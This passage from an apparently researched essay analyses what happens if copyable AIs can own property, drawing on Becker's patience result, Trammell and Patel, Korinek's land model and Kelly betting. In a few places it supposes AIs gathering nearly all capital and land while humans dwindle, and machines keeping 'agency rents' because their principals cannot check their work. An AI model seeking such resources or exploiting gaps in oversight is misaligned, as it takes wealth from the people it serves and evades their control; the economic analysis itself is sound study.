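Other people also tried to get the money early. Franklin's descendants sued for it in 1890, and Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*, quotes the Philadelphia judge who ruled against them because a charity may last forever. Schwartz also says officials in both cities diverted large sums to public debts and pet projects. In 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to give Boston's fund to a technical school, but the state's highest court refused to end the trust. A 1977 bill to give the money to Boston University failed when the court found it unconstitutional. After the 200 years were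 over, legislators passed another law that gave the fund to the school.

An AI in Franklin's position could have sued the Philadelphia borrowers in time and moved Boston's money into shares. Franklin died in 1790 and could not revise his plan after that. But the AI's wealth would have had less protection than the funds did, because the judges in 1960 were enforcing a gift to the public, and a legislature can tax a rich private owner.

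## Saving, patience and who ends up owning the capital

If one owner spends a smaller share of its wealth each year than other owners do, and earns the same return, its share of the world's capital keeps growing. Given enough time, it will own nearly all of it. Making more copies of itself doesn't directly change this. The argument rests on economic models and arithmetic, and how it applies to AI depends on how patient AI owners would be, which nobody knows.

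### The most patient owner

An owner with a discount rate of 5% a year values $105 of spending next year about as much as $100 today. It adds to its savings when they return more than 5% a year and runs them down when they return less. A more patient owner has a lower discount rate, so it keeps saving at returns too low for less patient owners.

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differed in patience, the most patient would eventually own all the capital and the rest would live at subsistence. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this in which the rest live on their wages.

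Suppose a patient family has a discount rate of 2% and an impatient family has one of 5%. Capital earns a 6% return at first, so both families save. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls as capital accumulates. Once the return drops below 5%, the impatient family starts selling its capital to spend more now, while the patient family keeps saving. The return stops falling at 2%, where the patient family is content to keep what it has, and by then the impatient family has sold everything.

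A gap of a tenth of a percentage point would produce the same result, but more slowly. Starting wealth doesn't affect the final result either, so the patient family could begin with a single machine. Becker's proof concerns the steady state, in which nobody's wealth changes. Economists later found versions of the model in which the economy never settles into one.

The result needs several assumptions:

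- Each owner's discount rate stays the same however rich or poor it becomes.
- Owners live forever, or care about their heirs exactly as they care about themselves.
- Everyone earns the same return and faces no risk.
- Nobody can borrow against future wages.
- No new owners arrive, and no government redistributes wealth.

Human families don't meet the second assumption because their fortunes are often split up at death. An AI owner that restored itself from backups would come much closer to meeting it.

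New arrivals can also prevent the most patient from owning everything. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) model an economy with a steady inflow of new owners who live forever, start with nothing and are not part of anyone else's plans. In some cases the most patient still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient owners keep some of it. A plausible reason is that existing owners must keep saving to hold capital per head steady, and they will do so only while the return stays above their own discount rate. At a return that high, somewhat less patient owners may save too. Copies would count as such new arrivals if their original gave them nothing and didn't care what became of them, but not if it shared its wealth with them.

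### When capital can replace labor

In Becker's model, people who lose their capital still earn wages, and in real economies wages have risen as capital accumulated. Trammell and Patel argue in a 2025 essay that this happened because capital has needed labor to be useful. For example, a third hammer is worth little to someone with two hands. Saving by the rich has therefore lowered the return on capital and raised pay, which kept capital's share of income from growing without limit. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view, at least for the United States.

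Trammell and Patel illustrate the point with a desert where a few people own all the oases. If each owner keeps digging new ones, water becomes so plentiful that its price falls proportionally more than the quantity sold rises. The owners earn less in total, and the people who buy water are better off.

The correction would fail if AI and robots could do all the work. Robots would remain useful as they multiplied, capital's share of income would rise towards 100%, and the wealth gap between owners who saved more and those who saved less would keep growing. If everyone had the same saving rate and returns, inequality would settle at a high level. The essay illustrates this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving or returns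 would push inequality higher.

Today, the founders of new companies often become richer than the holders of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are AIs that somebody owns. If AI founders owned themselves, new fortunes would still appear, but they would belong to AIs.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital would ever take all income. (Thomas Piketty is the French economist who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate.) As long as human labor keeps any value, wages can shrink to a negligible share of income only if capital grows forever. That requires each additional machine to earn more than its depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Albrecht suggests that the best AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models outdo it. If savers want another 3%, machines have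 to earn over 33% a year, however many already exist. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level, and capital's share of income might then stop rising at 70% or 80%.

This is a strong objection to the prediction about wages, but it hardly affects the prediction about who owns the capital. If accumulation stops because returns have fallen to what savers demand, the economy is in Becker's steady state, where the most patient own everything. Albrecht assumes that all savers have the same discount rate, perhaps 3% to 5%. If some owners had a rate of 0.1%, machines would need to earn only 30.1%, and those owners would keep building after everyone else had stopped.

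In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects the premises. He objects that they assume, without saying so in their essay, that humans will remain the main owners of capital and keep investing sensibly when machines can outthink them. He expects that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs that somebody has told to pursue them. A reader commenting under the essay similarly argues that AIs will have better information about which new kinds of capital to buy.

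The essay's reasoning about saving applies to any owner, human or not. Both replies to its premises make it more relevant to copyable owners, because they suggest that AI owners might earn higher returns as well as spend less.

### How long it would take

Suppose AI owners start with 1% of all capital and humans hold the other 99%. How long AI owners need to reach half depends on how much faster their wealth grows:

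Years to reach half = ln(99) ÷ (growth rate of AI wealth − growth rate of human wealth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(99) is about 4.6. It takes the same time again to get from half to 99%.

In one version, each group saves a fixed share of its income, 95% for AI owners and 60% for humans, and all income comes from capital. With a return of r, AI wealth grows at 0.95 × r and human wealth at 0.60 × r:

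Years = ln(99) ÷ (0.35 × r)

With continuous compounding, the wait is 131 years at a 10% return and 26 years at 50%. If owners reinvest only once a year, the waits are about 141 and 36 years.

In another version, each owner spends a fixed share of its wealth equal to its discount rate, 2% for humans and 0.1% for AI owners. This is the best plan for an owner that gets the same extra satisfaction from every doubling of its spending. Human wealth then grows at r − 0.02 and AI wealth at r − 0.001, so the return cancels out:

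Years = ln(99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.001) = 242

| Yearly return | Years with fixed saving rates | Years with fixed spending from wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 263 | 242 |
| 10% | 131 | 242 |
| 50% | 26 | 242 |

The two versions differ in how much humans spend when returns are high. A person with 1 million dollars at a 50% return receives 500,000 dollars a year. If they save 60% of that income, they spend 200,000 dollars, a fifth of their fortune. If they instead spend 2% of their wealth each year, they spend only 20,000 dollars and reinvest the other 480,000. Most people would probably fall in between, so in a fast-growing economy AI owners might need anywhere from a few decades to more than two centuries.

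The return in these formulas is net of depreciation, so Albrecht's point about obsolete hardware matters here too. If machines earn 40% of their price each year but lose 30% of their value, the net return is 10%. With fixed saving rates, the wait is then 131 years, compared with 33 if depreciation is ignored.

Higher returns for AI owners would shorten the wait. With fixed spending from wealth, an advantage of one percentage point would cut it from 242 years to 158. Assuming a higher human discount rate would also shorten it. Estimates from studies of living people run as high as 12% to 20% a year, and at 12% the wait would be 39 years.

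The calculation treats all humans alike, but some human owners spend their wealth very slowly. Suppose a tenth of human capital sits in trusts and foundations that, like the AI owners, spend only 0.1% of their wealth a year. The trusts' wealth and AI wealth would then grow at the same rate, so AI owners would never hold more than about 9% of all capital, and the trusts would end up with the other 91%. Trammell and Patel expect slow-spending trusts to receive a growing share of income for this reason.

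### Why the number of copies drops out

Neither formula depends on the number of copies. If a lineage divides its wealth W equally among N copies, each has W ÷ N. With a saving rate of 95%, each copy saves 0.95 × r × W ÷ N a year, so all N copies together save 0.95 × r × W, the same as a single owner would. Under the other formula, each copy spends 0.1% of its share, so the lineage still spends 0.1% of the whole.

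Copies that work for pay don't change this once wages have fallen to the break-even level, because buying hardware for a copy then earns no more than any other investment. Early copies could still earn profits before then. If each group spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every year, and those profits raised the AI owners' starting share of capital from 1% to 5%, the AI owners would hold half of it in 155 years instead of 242.

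Copies that don't work slow the growth of a lineage's wealth. A lineage with 10 million dollars and a 10% return receives 1 million dollars a year. If it saves 95% of this, it has 50,000 dollars left to spend, enough to run five idle copies at 10,000 dollars each. If it runs ten instead, its saving rate falls to 90%. If every AI lineage did the same, AI owners would need 153 years instead of 131 to own half the capital.

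Trammell and Patel likewise conclude that the people with the highest birthrates will not inherit the earth, unless governments permanently limit how far the highest incomes can rise above the typical one. Saving would then bring little advantage, and the future could belong to whoever had the most descendants. If the limit also covered AI owners, copying themselves would become the way to gain a larger share.

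### Reasons to expect patient AI owners

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, names greater patience and higher productivity as ways for AI agents to accumulate resources. AI owners may be more patient partly because they don't age. A person with a 1% chance of dying each year has reason to add about one percentage point to their discount rate, because they may not live to enjoy what they save. Backups would remove most of that risk for an AI owner.

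AI owners may also need to spend less. With a fortune of 500,000 dollars, a human who needs 20,000 a year to live has to spend 4% of it each year, while an AI that costs 10,000 a year to run has to spend 2%. This advantage disappears among the very rich, since almost any living or running cost is tiny compared with a billion dollars.

An AI's goals may also have no natural limit. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell mentions exploring the universe, competing for political or religious influence, and the utilitarian goal of creating as many happy beings as possible. An owner with such a goal can always use more capital later, so it has less reason to spend now.

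Evolution might explain part of human impatience. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers considers a mother who can either use a resource now or save it for her daughter, who will be the same age a generation later. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so natural selection favors saving only if it at least doubles the benefit. To double in a generation of 30 years, savings must grow by ln(2) ÷ 30, or 2.3% a year, and Rogers arrives at a long-term interest rate of about 2%. An exact copy carries everything its original does, so the benefit would not have to double, and the growth rate required by the same formula would be zero.

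Rogers also adds the rate of population growth to the discount rate, because a descendant born later is a smaller part of a larger population. This effect could be very large among copies. If their number grew by 50% a year, a copy made next year would count for a third less than a copy made today. But an owner with such preferences would want to make copies quickly rather than buy luxuries, so it would still reinvest nearly everything it earned.

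Robson and Szentes (2008), in their comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, share Rogers's approach but show that the 2% figure does not follow. A mother who gives birth at 20 would need her savings to double in the 20 years before her daughter reaches the same age, which takes growth of 3.5% a year. A mother who gives birth at 30 would need 2.3%. One market interest rate cannot suit both, so most mothers would either save nothing for this purpose or save as much as they could. Rogers also values all children alike, although a child who inherits has better prospects than one who doesn't. In Robson and Szentes's own example, the return that makes saving worthwhile depends in a complicated way on survival rates at different ages.

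Their calculation still includes the halving of shared genes, so exact copying would remove one reason for impatience. But an AI's preferences come from training, so exact copying does not imply any particular discount rate for AI, and Rogers's argument is mainly relevant to which lineages would do well after many rounds of copying.

Models of evolution usually favor patience. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica, Weinschelbaum and colleagues, 2015) treats it as a problem that these models favor the patient even over the smart, and presents a game between farmers and sheriffs in which impatience can evolve.

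### Reasons to expect impatience

Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an emulation running 100 times as fast as a human would experience a calendar year as a century, so a 10% annual return would seem very small for the wait. If such a mind discounts the future by 0.1% for each year it experiences, its discount rate is about 10% per calendar year, five times that of a human who discounts at 2%. Hanson adds that if fast minds also made wealth grow faster, interest rates would rise, and slower people would be much more tempted to save. An AI could avoid the wait by pausing itself, as long as somebody else looked after its investments.

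AI models also go out of date. An AI owner whose skills no longer sell can live on its shares, so it need not lose its fortune. But it may have to upgrade itself to keep managing its money well, and the upgraded version might have different aims. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the owner has a reason to raise its discount rate from 0.1% to 2.1%. It would then be slightly less patient than the humans in the example, and AI owners' share of the capital would shrink.

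Training could also make an AI save less. A developer might train it to give most of its income to its users, and it might pick up impatience from the human writing it learned from. Researchers can ask a language model whether it would prefer 100 dollars now or 110 dollars in a year, but the answer might only repeat what people tend to say and would be weak evidence of how an AI would manage its own fortune for a century.

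In the interview, Imas objects that once people have all the capital they want, returns fall and spending becomes more attractive than investing. Trammell answers that some rich people already seem to want more capital without limit. Patel thinks a couple of such owners would be enough to dominate the economy.

Imas may well be right about most AI owners, just as most people eventually want to enjoy their money. But Becker's result depends mainly on the most patient owner. If only one AI owner in a thousand had a discount rate of 0.1%, everyone else had a rate of 2%, and these few started with 0.001% of all capital, they would own half of it after about 606 years. With the fixed saving rates and a 50% return, they would need 66 years. If patient owners are rare, the outcome takes much longer, which gives taxes, wars and changes of mind more time to prevent it.

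### Which investors survive

The calculations so far assume a guaranteed return. When investments are risky, an owner can save more than everyone else and still fall behind by putting too much or too little of its wealth into them.

Suppose that once a year an owner can make a bet that triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. If the owner stakes half of its wealth each time, a win doubles its wealth and a loss halves it. One win and one loss cancel out, so its wealth typically doesn't grow over the long run, even though the average across all possible outcomes grows by 25% a year. If it stakes a quarter, a win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75. One of each leaves it 12.5% richer after two years, or about 6% a year, which is the highest long-run growth rate that any stake can give.

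The Kelly rule generalizes this. An investor who follows it maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, because the logarithm tracks long-run growth. Trammell and Patel apply the rule to the whole economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, then given enough time, the owners who roughly follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly hold almost everything. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2002) proves a similar result for biological populations. A population with any other attitude to risk almost certainly becomes vanishingly small relative to one with logarithmic preferences.

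Hanson's 1994 essay reaches the same kind of caution from a different starting point. It suggests in a footnote that evolution should favor values that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term, up to nearly the total wealth of the world, and that this seems to imply logarithmic caution over short, independent periods. A risk-neutral owner cares only about the average result, so it would seem to do best by staking everything on the bet every year. If it starts with 1 million dollars, it has about one chance in a million of having anything left after 20 years, and in that case it would be owed 3.5 quadrillion dollars. The world does not contain that much wealth, so nobody could pay the winnings, and the real average is lower than the one that made the bets look attractive. An owner that staked a quarter of its wealth each year would typically have a little over 3 million dollars after 20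 years.

In a 2006 paper, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that investors' attitudes to risk don't affect their long-run survival in a market if they can trade on every possible event, save optimally and live in an economy of limited size. Survival then depends on an owner's discount rate plus a penalty for wrong forecasts, and wealth shifts over time to the owner with the lowest total. Suppose an AI with a discount rate of 0.1% believes that some yearly event has a 60% chance when the true chance is 50%. Its penalty is about 2% a year, which brings its total to about 2.1%. The AI would slowly lose its wealth to a human who had a discount rate of 2% and judged the odds correctly. Where people cannot trade on every event, this result can fail, and investors with poor judgment may survive.

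### A thousand copies, one bet or many

Copying does not affect risk and saving in the same way. Suppose a lineage divides 1 million dollars equally among 1,000 copies, and each copy invests its 1,000 dollars in a venture with an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all. If the ventures are independent, about 500 succeed, and the lineage has about 1.5 million dollars at the end of the year. If all the copies make the same bet, the lineage ends up with either 3 million dollars or nothing.

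After ten such years, the difference is very large:

| How the lineage invests | Typical wealth after ten years | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ventures, money shared out again each year | 57 million dollars | almost none |
| Independent ventures, each copy keeps its own winnings | 59 million dollars | 38% |
| Same venture, everything staked | nothing | 99.9% |
| Same venture, a quarter staked each year | 1.8 million dollars | none |

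Independent ventures protect the lineage fully only if the copies share their winnings. If they keep separate accounts and stake everything each year, about one copy in a thousand, or possibly none, is still solvent after ten years. A single owner could spread its money over 1,000 ventures without making any copies. Copies help when each venture needs someone skilled to run it, but identical copies are likely to misjudge the same things and choose the same venture.

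Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, expects natural selection in a large population to produce very little caution about risks that strike individuals separately, and strong, logarithmic caution about risks that strike everyone together. Hanson suggests this may be why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or a plague. By the same reasoning, a successful lineage would let its copies take bold risks in separate ventures but be careful about anything that could ruin them all.

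Shared risk can also make patience less useful. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins describes a population that each year has an even chance of doubling or dying out, so its expected size stays constant. Patience matters only if the population survives, and a surviving population doubles every year, so a descendant born a year later counts for half as much. Selection then favors more impatience than it would if the same risk struck individuals separately. A lineage whose copies could all fail from one flaw would be in a similar position, though selection would still not favor spending that adds nothing to its growth.

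A lineage might also gain from having copies that differ in caution. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, study populations that choose between shared and independent risks, and find that a mixture of attitudes gives the fastest long-run growth. A nearly ideal mixture spreads individuals evenly between complete indifference to risk and about twice the caution of the Kelly rule. Humans vary in caution without any planning, but exact copies start with the same attitude, so a lineage would have to retrain some of its members to get this mixture.

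## What happens to human owners

If AIs could own property and copy themselves, humans would probably earn less from work and own a smaller part of the world's wealth. Humans with enough land and shares could still live better than they do today. People who own little would be in danger even if AIs respected everyone's property, because they would have to compete with AIs to buy food, housing and energy. This section assumes that property rights hold, and its evidence comes from economic models, arithmetic and a few historical comparisons.

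Suppose a woman earns 40,000 dollars a year in wages and 10,000 from shares. After AIs take over most work, her wages fall to 2,000 dollars and her shares pay 100,000, so her total income roughly doubles. If the whole economy has grown tenfold, her share of its income is about a fifth of what it was. Whether she lives better depends on prices. If food, housing and energy used to cost her 20,000 dollars and now cost 90,000, she has 12,000 left for everything else, compared with 30,000 before. Her wages, her share of all income and what she can consume are separate, so we can often learn little about one from an argument about another.

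### One technology, two opposite results

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines as two populations that follow the same rules. Both absorb resources, supply labor, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much each member absorbs. A human absorbs food and housing, and a machine absorbs electricity and spare parts. Korinek kept this framework in later versions of the model, including a 2019 talk, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, which applies it to American national accounts. In 2018, human consumption was 68% of output. Korinek counts investment, another 18%, as absorption by machines. Humans own today's machines, however, so that 18% ultimately serves human owners.

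In the simplest version of the model, output is:

Y = Tᵅ × (Aₕ × H + Aₘ × M)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is the amount of a single good that everyone consumes, and T is the amount of land, which stands for any fixed resource. H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. The exponent α is the fraction of output that landowners receive as rent.

Suppose α is one half and there is one unit of land. Output is then the square root of total effective labor. A human supplies 1 unit of labor and a machine supplies 4, and each needs 1 unit of the good to survive.

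- With no machines, the population grows until output just feeds everyone. That happens at a population of 1, when output is also 1.
- If humans own all the land, they run machines until one more machine would produce only its own upkeep. Effective labor is then 4 and output is 2, which supports about 1.33 humans and 0.67 machines.
- If machines own all the land, they spend the rent on more machines. Their number grows to 4, effective labor is 16 and output is 4. A human who looked for work would earn one eighth of what a human needs to live.

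| | Humans alone | Humans own the land | Machines own the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Wage of one human | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total land rent | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The two cases have the same machines and differ only in who collects the rent on land. The human population grows by a third if humans collect it and dies out if they don't. Human wages fall in both cases, but humans who own the land gain more in rent than they lose in wages.

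An economy can work without human customers. In the last column of the table, the machines absorb all 4 units themselves. Korinek calls it a fallacy to argue, as people sometimes do, that an economy will always need humans to buy what it produces.

The model measures success by population because any extra income turns into extra people, as in the Malthusian economies of the past. Most countries no longer work this way. If the human population stayed at 1, each human landowner would receive 1.25 units, with 0.25 from wages and 1 from rent. If the machines were ten times as productive, the wage would fall to 0.025, but each landowner's total income would rise to about 10, roughly ten times what it was without machines.

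With these numbers, machines with a productivity below 2 would produce less than their upkeep, so humans who owned the land would not run them.

### Emancipated but broke

When humans own all the land, each machine produces exactly what it needs to survive. This could mean that humans own the machines and pay for their upkeep. Korinek points out that the machines could also be "emancipated but broke". In that case they are legally free, sell their labor and keep their wages, but they own no land and their wages only cover their running costs.

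The two readings give humans the same income. Giving AIs the right to earn and keep wages therefore need not reduce that income, as long as competition holds those wages at the AIs' running cost. Human owners start to lose out when AIs have money left over after covering that cost and use it to buy land.

Korinek suggests this could happen if sufficiently intelligent machines collect agency rents, meaning extra income that an agent can keep because the person it works for can't check what it does. In a later version of Korinek's model, AIs might also start with some property or save more patiently than humans. Copyable owners could also save the profits that early copies earn before wages fall.

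AIs could own some land without immediately threatening human survival. In the example, humans need to keep about 56% of the land to support a population of 1, the same as before machines existed. If machine productivity is 40 instead of 4, each piece of land earns so much more rent that they need to keep only 5%.

### The three conditions

Korinek's main result concerns the long run. If machines keep getting more productive, the income a human can earn from work falls towards zero, and so does the number of humans, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

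1. Humans keep everything except what machines need to survive, so that AIs have in effect no property rights.
2. None of the fixed resources needed to produce what humans consume are valuable to AIs.
3. Human labor is essential for producing something that AIs themselves can't do without.

The first condition is stricter than the worked example requires. If humans kept a constant fraction of the land, even 5%, their rent would grow with machine productivity and support more and more people. Human numbers fall towards zero only if their fraction of the land shrinks faster than rents rise. The result therefore seems to depend on AIs eventually owning nearly all the land once they can buy it. That is possible if AI owners are more patient than every human owner, but human trusts that spend very little could hold on to land for centuries.

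Copyable owners would not meet the first condition as written, because they could own more than they need for their upkeep. A law could still come close to meeting it by letting them own money and hardware but not land.

The second condition almost certainly fails, at least on Earth. A hectare of good wheat land grows enough calories for about 30 people. The same area covered with solar panels in a sunny region would generate roughly 100 kilowatts on average, enough for 100 copies if each needed one kilowatt. Leaving aside the cost of farming and panels, AIs could outbid wheat farmers once each copy could pay about a third as much for power as a person pays for calories. The competition would be weaker if AIs preferred places where people don't grow food, such as deserts or space. Even there, they might need metals, water or launch sites that humans also want.

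The third condition requires that AIs be unable to manage without humans. It would hold if, for example, AIs needed chips that only humans could make. It would not hold if humans just did some of the work more cheaply, since AIs could still do that work themselves. A law could create the condition by requiring a human signature on every contract. Humans could then charge AIs for signing, but the payments would depend on the law and not on anything humans produce.

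### Would AIs pay humans to work?

A human who owns nothing can live only by working, so it matters a great deal whether AIs would hire people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that they might, even after AIs become better than humans at every task. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour. Preparing her own tax return would take Alice half an hour and lose her 500 dollars of billing. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. Alice's time is so valuable that she saves 200 dollars by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

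They also imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but repairs would take time away from mathematics. It might therefore hire humans to do them, perhaps in exchange for the formula for a vaccine.

Copying weakens this argument. If Alice could run a copy of herself for 100 dollars an hour, the copy would finish the tax return for 50 dollars, and Betty would have to charge less than that. Salib and Goldstein recognize that AIs can copy themselves, so they expect AIs to run short of chips or energy rather than time.

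Whether AIs would still gain by hiring humans depends on whether energy or chips are scarce. Humans need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would rather do a repair itself than spend more energy keeping a human alive to do it. Salib and Goldstein accept that human labor would have no advantage in that case. But humans don't need chips. Suppose a repair would occupy an AI's chip for an hour, and the AI could earn 50 dollars by using the chip for something else. The AI would gain by paying a human 15 dollars to do the repair.

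Comparative advantage would probably not protect human wages for long, because factories can make more chips. As they do, the price of an hour of chip time falls until it only covers the cost of the chip and its electricity. If that is 50 cents an hour, nobody will pay a human more than about 50 cents for work that a chip can do in an hour. The protection would last longer if something stopped the supply of chips from growing.

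Humans might also remain better than AIs at some jobs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that some kinds of training data may be hard to get, that human hands may be better than robots at delicate work, and that AIs trained on human writing might like having humans do certain things. They don't expect large advantages of this kind to last forever. In an online reply about whether AIs would soon own everything, they also mentioned cost disease, in which work that doesn't become more productive tends to take up a growing share of spending. For instance, a string quartet still needs four players, so concerts have become expensive compared with clothes.

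*What will remain for people to do*, a paper on work in a world where AI is better at every economically useful task, gives two further reasons some jobs might remain. Customers may prefer work done by humans, and people may insist that humans make certain moral judgments. These reasons are convincing when humans have most of the money. If AIs owned most of the wealth, human musicians and judges would depend on spending by human owners or by AIs that happened to share human tastes.

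The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* has a similar weakness. It argues that humans won't become obsolete as horses did, partly because humans own the AIs and will spend their gains on things other humans can produce. If AIs owned themselves, some of those gains would go to AIs instead.

Human owners are more like the farmers who replaced their horses with tractors than like the horses, which owned neither the farms nor the tractors. Many of those farmers gained from the change. The comparison with horses comes up often in this debate. Korinek uses humans and horses as an example of two populations that lived together for centuries until tractors made horses useless on farms. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

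Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* also argues for giving AIs economic rights, but its argument does not depend on AIs wanting human labor. The essay allows for a time when human work is completely obsolete and people are pure rentiers, living entirely on income from property. AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview with Assadi, describes what people might own: land, computing companies, data companies, and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves.

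Assadi's assumption is safer because it doesn't require human labor to keep its value in competition with AIs that can copy themselves. But a rentier must already own property, and freeing AIs would also take some property away from today's owners. A developer that owns a skilled AI now collects everything the AI earns above its running costs. If the AI owned itself, it could keep that money.

In the interview, Assadi also asks why humans could not be upgraded to stay useful, if AIs can be. The host, Daniel Filan, answers that engineers can read and record what goes on inside an AI much more easily than inside a brain. Korinek expects that the richest people would be increasingly able to use their wealth to enhance their physical and mental abilities, which might start a similar race for resources between enhanced and ordinary humans.

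### Richer with a smaller share

Hanson gives the classic argument that ordinary humans could gain from an economy full of copies. Cheap copies lower the value of a person's ability to work, but they raise the total value of everything else, including land and company shares. A person who owns a bit of everything therefore gains more than they lose. In the 1994 essay, Hanson tells readers to expect their descendants to be rich even as their fraction of the world's wealth declines.

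Suppose two people can each expect future wages worth $600,000 today. One also owns $400,000 in shares and land, and the other owns $20,000. Then suppose AIs reduce the value of human work by 90% and make shares and land five times as valuable.

| Dollars | Diversified owner | Worker with few assets |
|---|---|---|
| Future wages, before | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Shares and land, before | 400,000 | 20,000 |
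| Total before | 1,000,000 | 620,000 |
| Future wages, after | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Shares and land, after | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Total after | 2,060,000 | 160,000 |

The first person's wealth doubles and the second loses about three quarters. They live in the same economy and lose exactly the same wages.

Hanson's argument requires a large part of what copies earn to reach human owners. In the 1994 essay, this happens through hardware loans from companies that humans own. Much of the money that copies spend on energy also goes to whoever owns the power stations and the land under them. If AIs bought the lending companies and the power stations, that income would go to AIs.

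Barnett predicts that AIs could eventually push human wages below subsistence, but he still expects existing owners to become richer. He argues that new workers bring inventions, larger markets and more opportunities to trade, so population growth usually benefits the people already there, especially owners of capital. Both can happen because population growth can raise a landlord's income while lowering a worker's pay.

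Barnett also answers the fear that AIs would multiply until everyone was poor. Under secure property rights, an AI has to pay for the hardware and energy it needs to copy itself. As these become scarce, their prices rise and copying becomes less attractive. He adds that humans would eventually reach the same limits without AI. At 1% growth a year, a human population would multiply by more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 years.

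Critics reply that whoever creates an AI leaves part of the long-term burden to others, since society has to share resources with it forever. This objection is convincing where a copy can claim public support or a vote. Where copies have to buy everything they use, they affect other people mainly by raising prices, which hurts those who need land and energy but benefits those who sell them. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for the people Hanson has in mind, and it is of little help to anyone who owns no land or capital.

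Barnett compares humans to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance while many of them stayed rich. British history supports this only in part, because landowners' fortunes depended on which land they held and what else they owned. The Grosvenor family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still among the richest in the country. But many families that owned only farmland had to sell after cheap American grain brought down rents from the 1870s.

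### How long growth can make up for a falling share

A group's wealth can grow while its share of the total shrinks, but only if returns stay high enough. In the earlier example, humans spend 2% of their wealth each year and AI owners 0.1%, and humans' share of all capital falls from 99% to half in 242 years whatever the return. At a steady return of 5%, human wealth grows by about 3% a year and after 242 years is roughly 1,400 times its starting level. At a return of 1%, humans spend more than they earn and end the same period with about 9% of their original wealth.

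This matters because growth is likely to slow when land and energy run short, and returns may then fall. Humans who had been getting richer would have to spend less or start drawing down their capital.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that economic growth would more than make up for the share of resources humans lose to AIs with property rights. It supposes that these AIs end up consuming half of all resources. If free AIs work harder and invent more than owned ones, the economy will eventually be more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and humans will be better off with their half. This would take about 70 years if AI rights added one percentage point to annual growth.

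Most of the evidence comes from systems of unfree human labor. Windfall Trust cites research which found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised national output by almost 18%. That is a large gain, but it happens only once and is far short of the doubling that the argument depends on. An AI also might not work harder for its own money, since that depends on how developers train it.

The argument also assumes that the AIs' share stops growing at half. With the spending rates above, humans' share would eventually fall by about 1.9% a year. AI rights would then have to add more than 1.9 percentage points to growth every year for humans to end up richer than if they had owned everything in a slower economy.

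### People who own little

Most people own too little to live like the diversified owner in Hanson's argument. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimates that the poorest half of the world's adults own about 2% of all wealth and the richest tenth own 76%. If humans' income from capital rose a hundredfold and kept going to the same people, the poorest half would still receive only a tiny part of it. An average across all humans would not show this.

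Hanson recognizes part of the problem, noting that tax laws encourage people to put most of their savings into a house, and that some people will fail to diversify and later ask politicians to fix their mistake. One remedy he suggests is to let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do this early, because once investors expect AIs to take most jobs, nobody will pay much for a claim on human wages.

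It would also help workers in poor countries less. Someone who expects to earn 2,000 dollars a year for 30 years could sell a tenth of those wages for about 3,000 dollars at 5% interest. Even if they bought shares with that money and the shares became ten times as valuable, a 5% return would be only about 1,500 dollars a year.

Homeowners have some protection when land becomes expensive because, unlike tenants, they don't have to pay rent. They still have to buy food and energy, and in many places property tax rises with the value of the land. They could sell their homes at a high price, but they would then need somewhere else to live.

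### When land and energy become expensive

Even people whose incomes rise could become poorer if the things they need become expensive enough. According to Korinek's *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), if the supply of land or another resource is fixed, its owners eventually receive all the gains from the new technology and workers end up worse off.

Land was also the scarce resource before industrialization. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that it was far more valuable relative to labor then than it is now. Industrialization made labor scarce instead, and wages rose as output grew roughly twentyfold. AIs that could do all human work would make labor plentiful again, much faster than human population growth could.

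Suppose a man's income triples from 20,000 dollars a year to 60,000. Computers, medicine and entertainment become almost free, but the cost of the food, housing and energy he needs rises from 10,000 dollars a year to 70,000. An inflation measure that gave enough weight to cheap electronics could show him getting richer even though he could no longer afford enough food.
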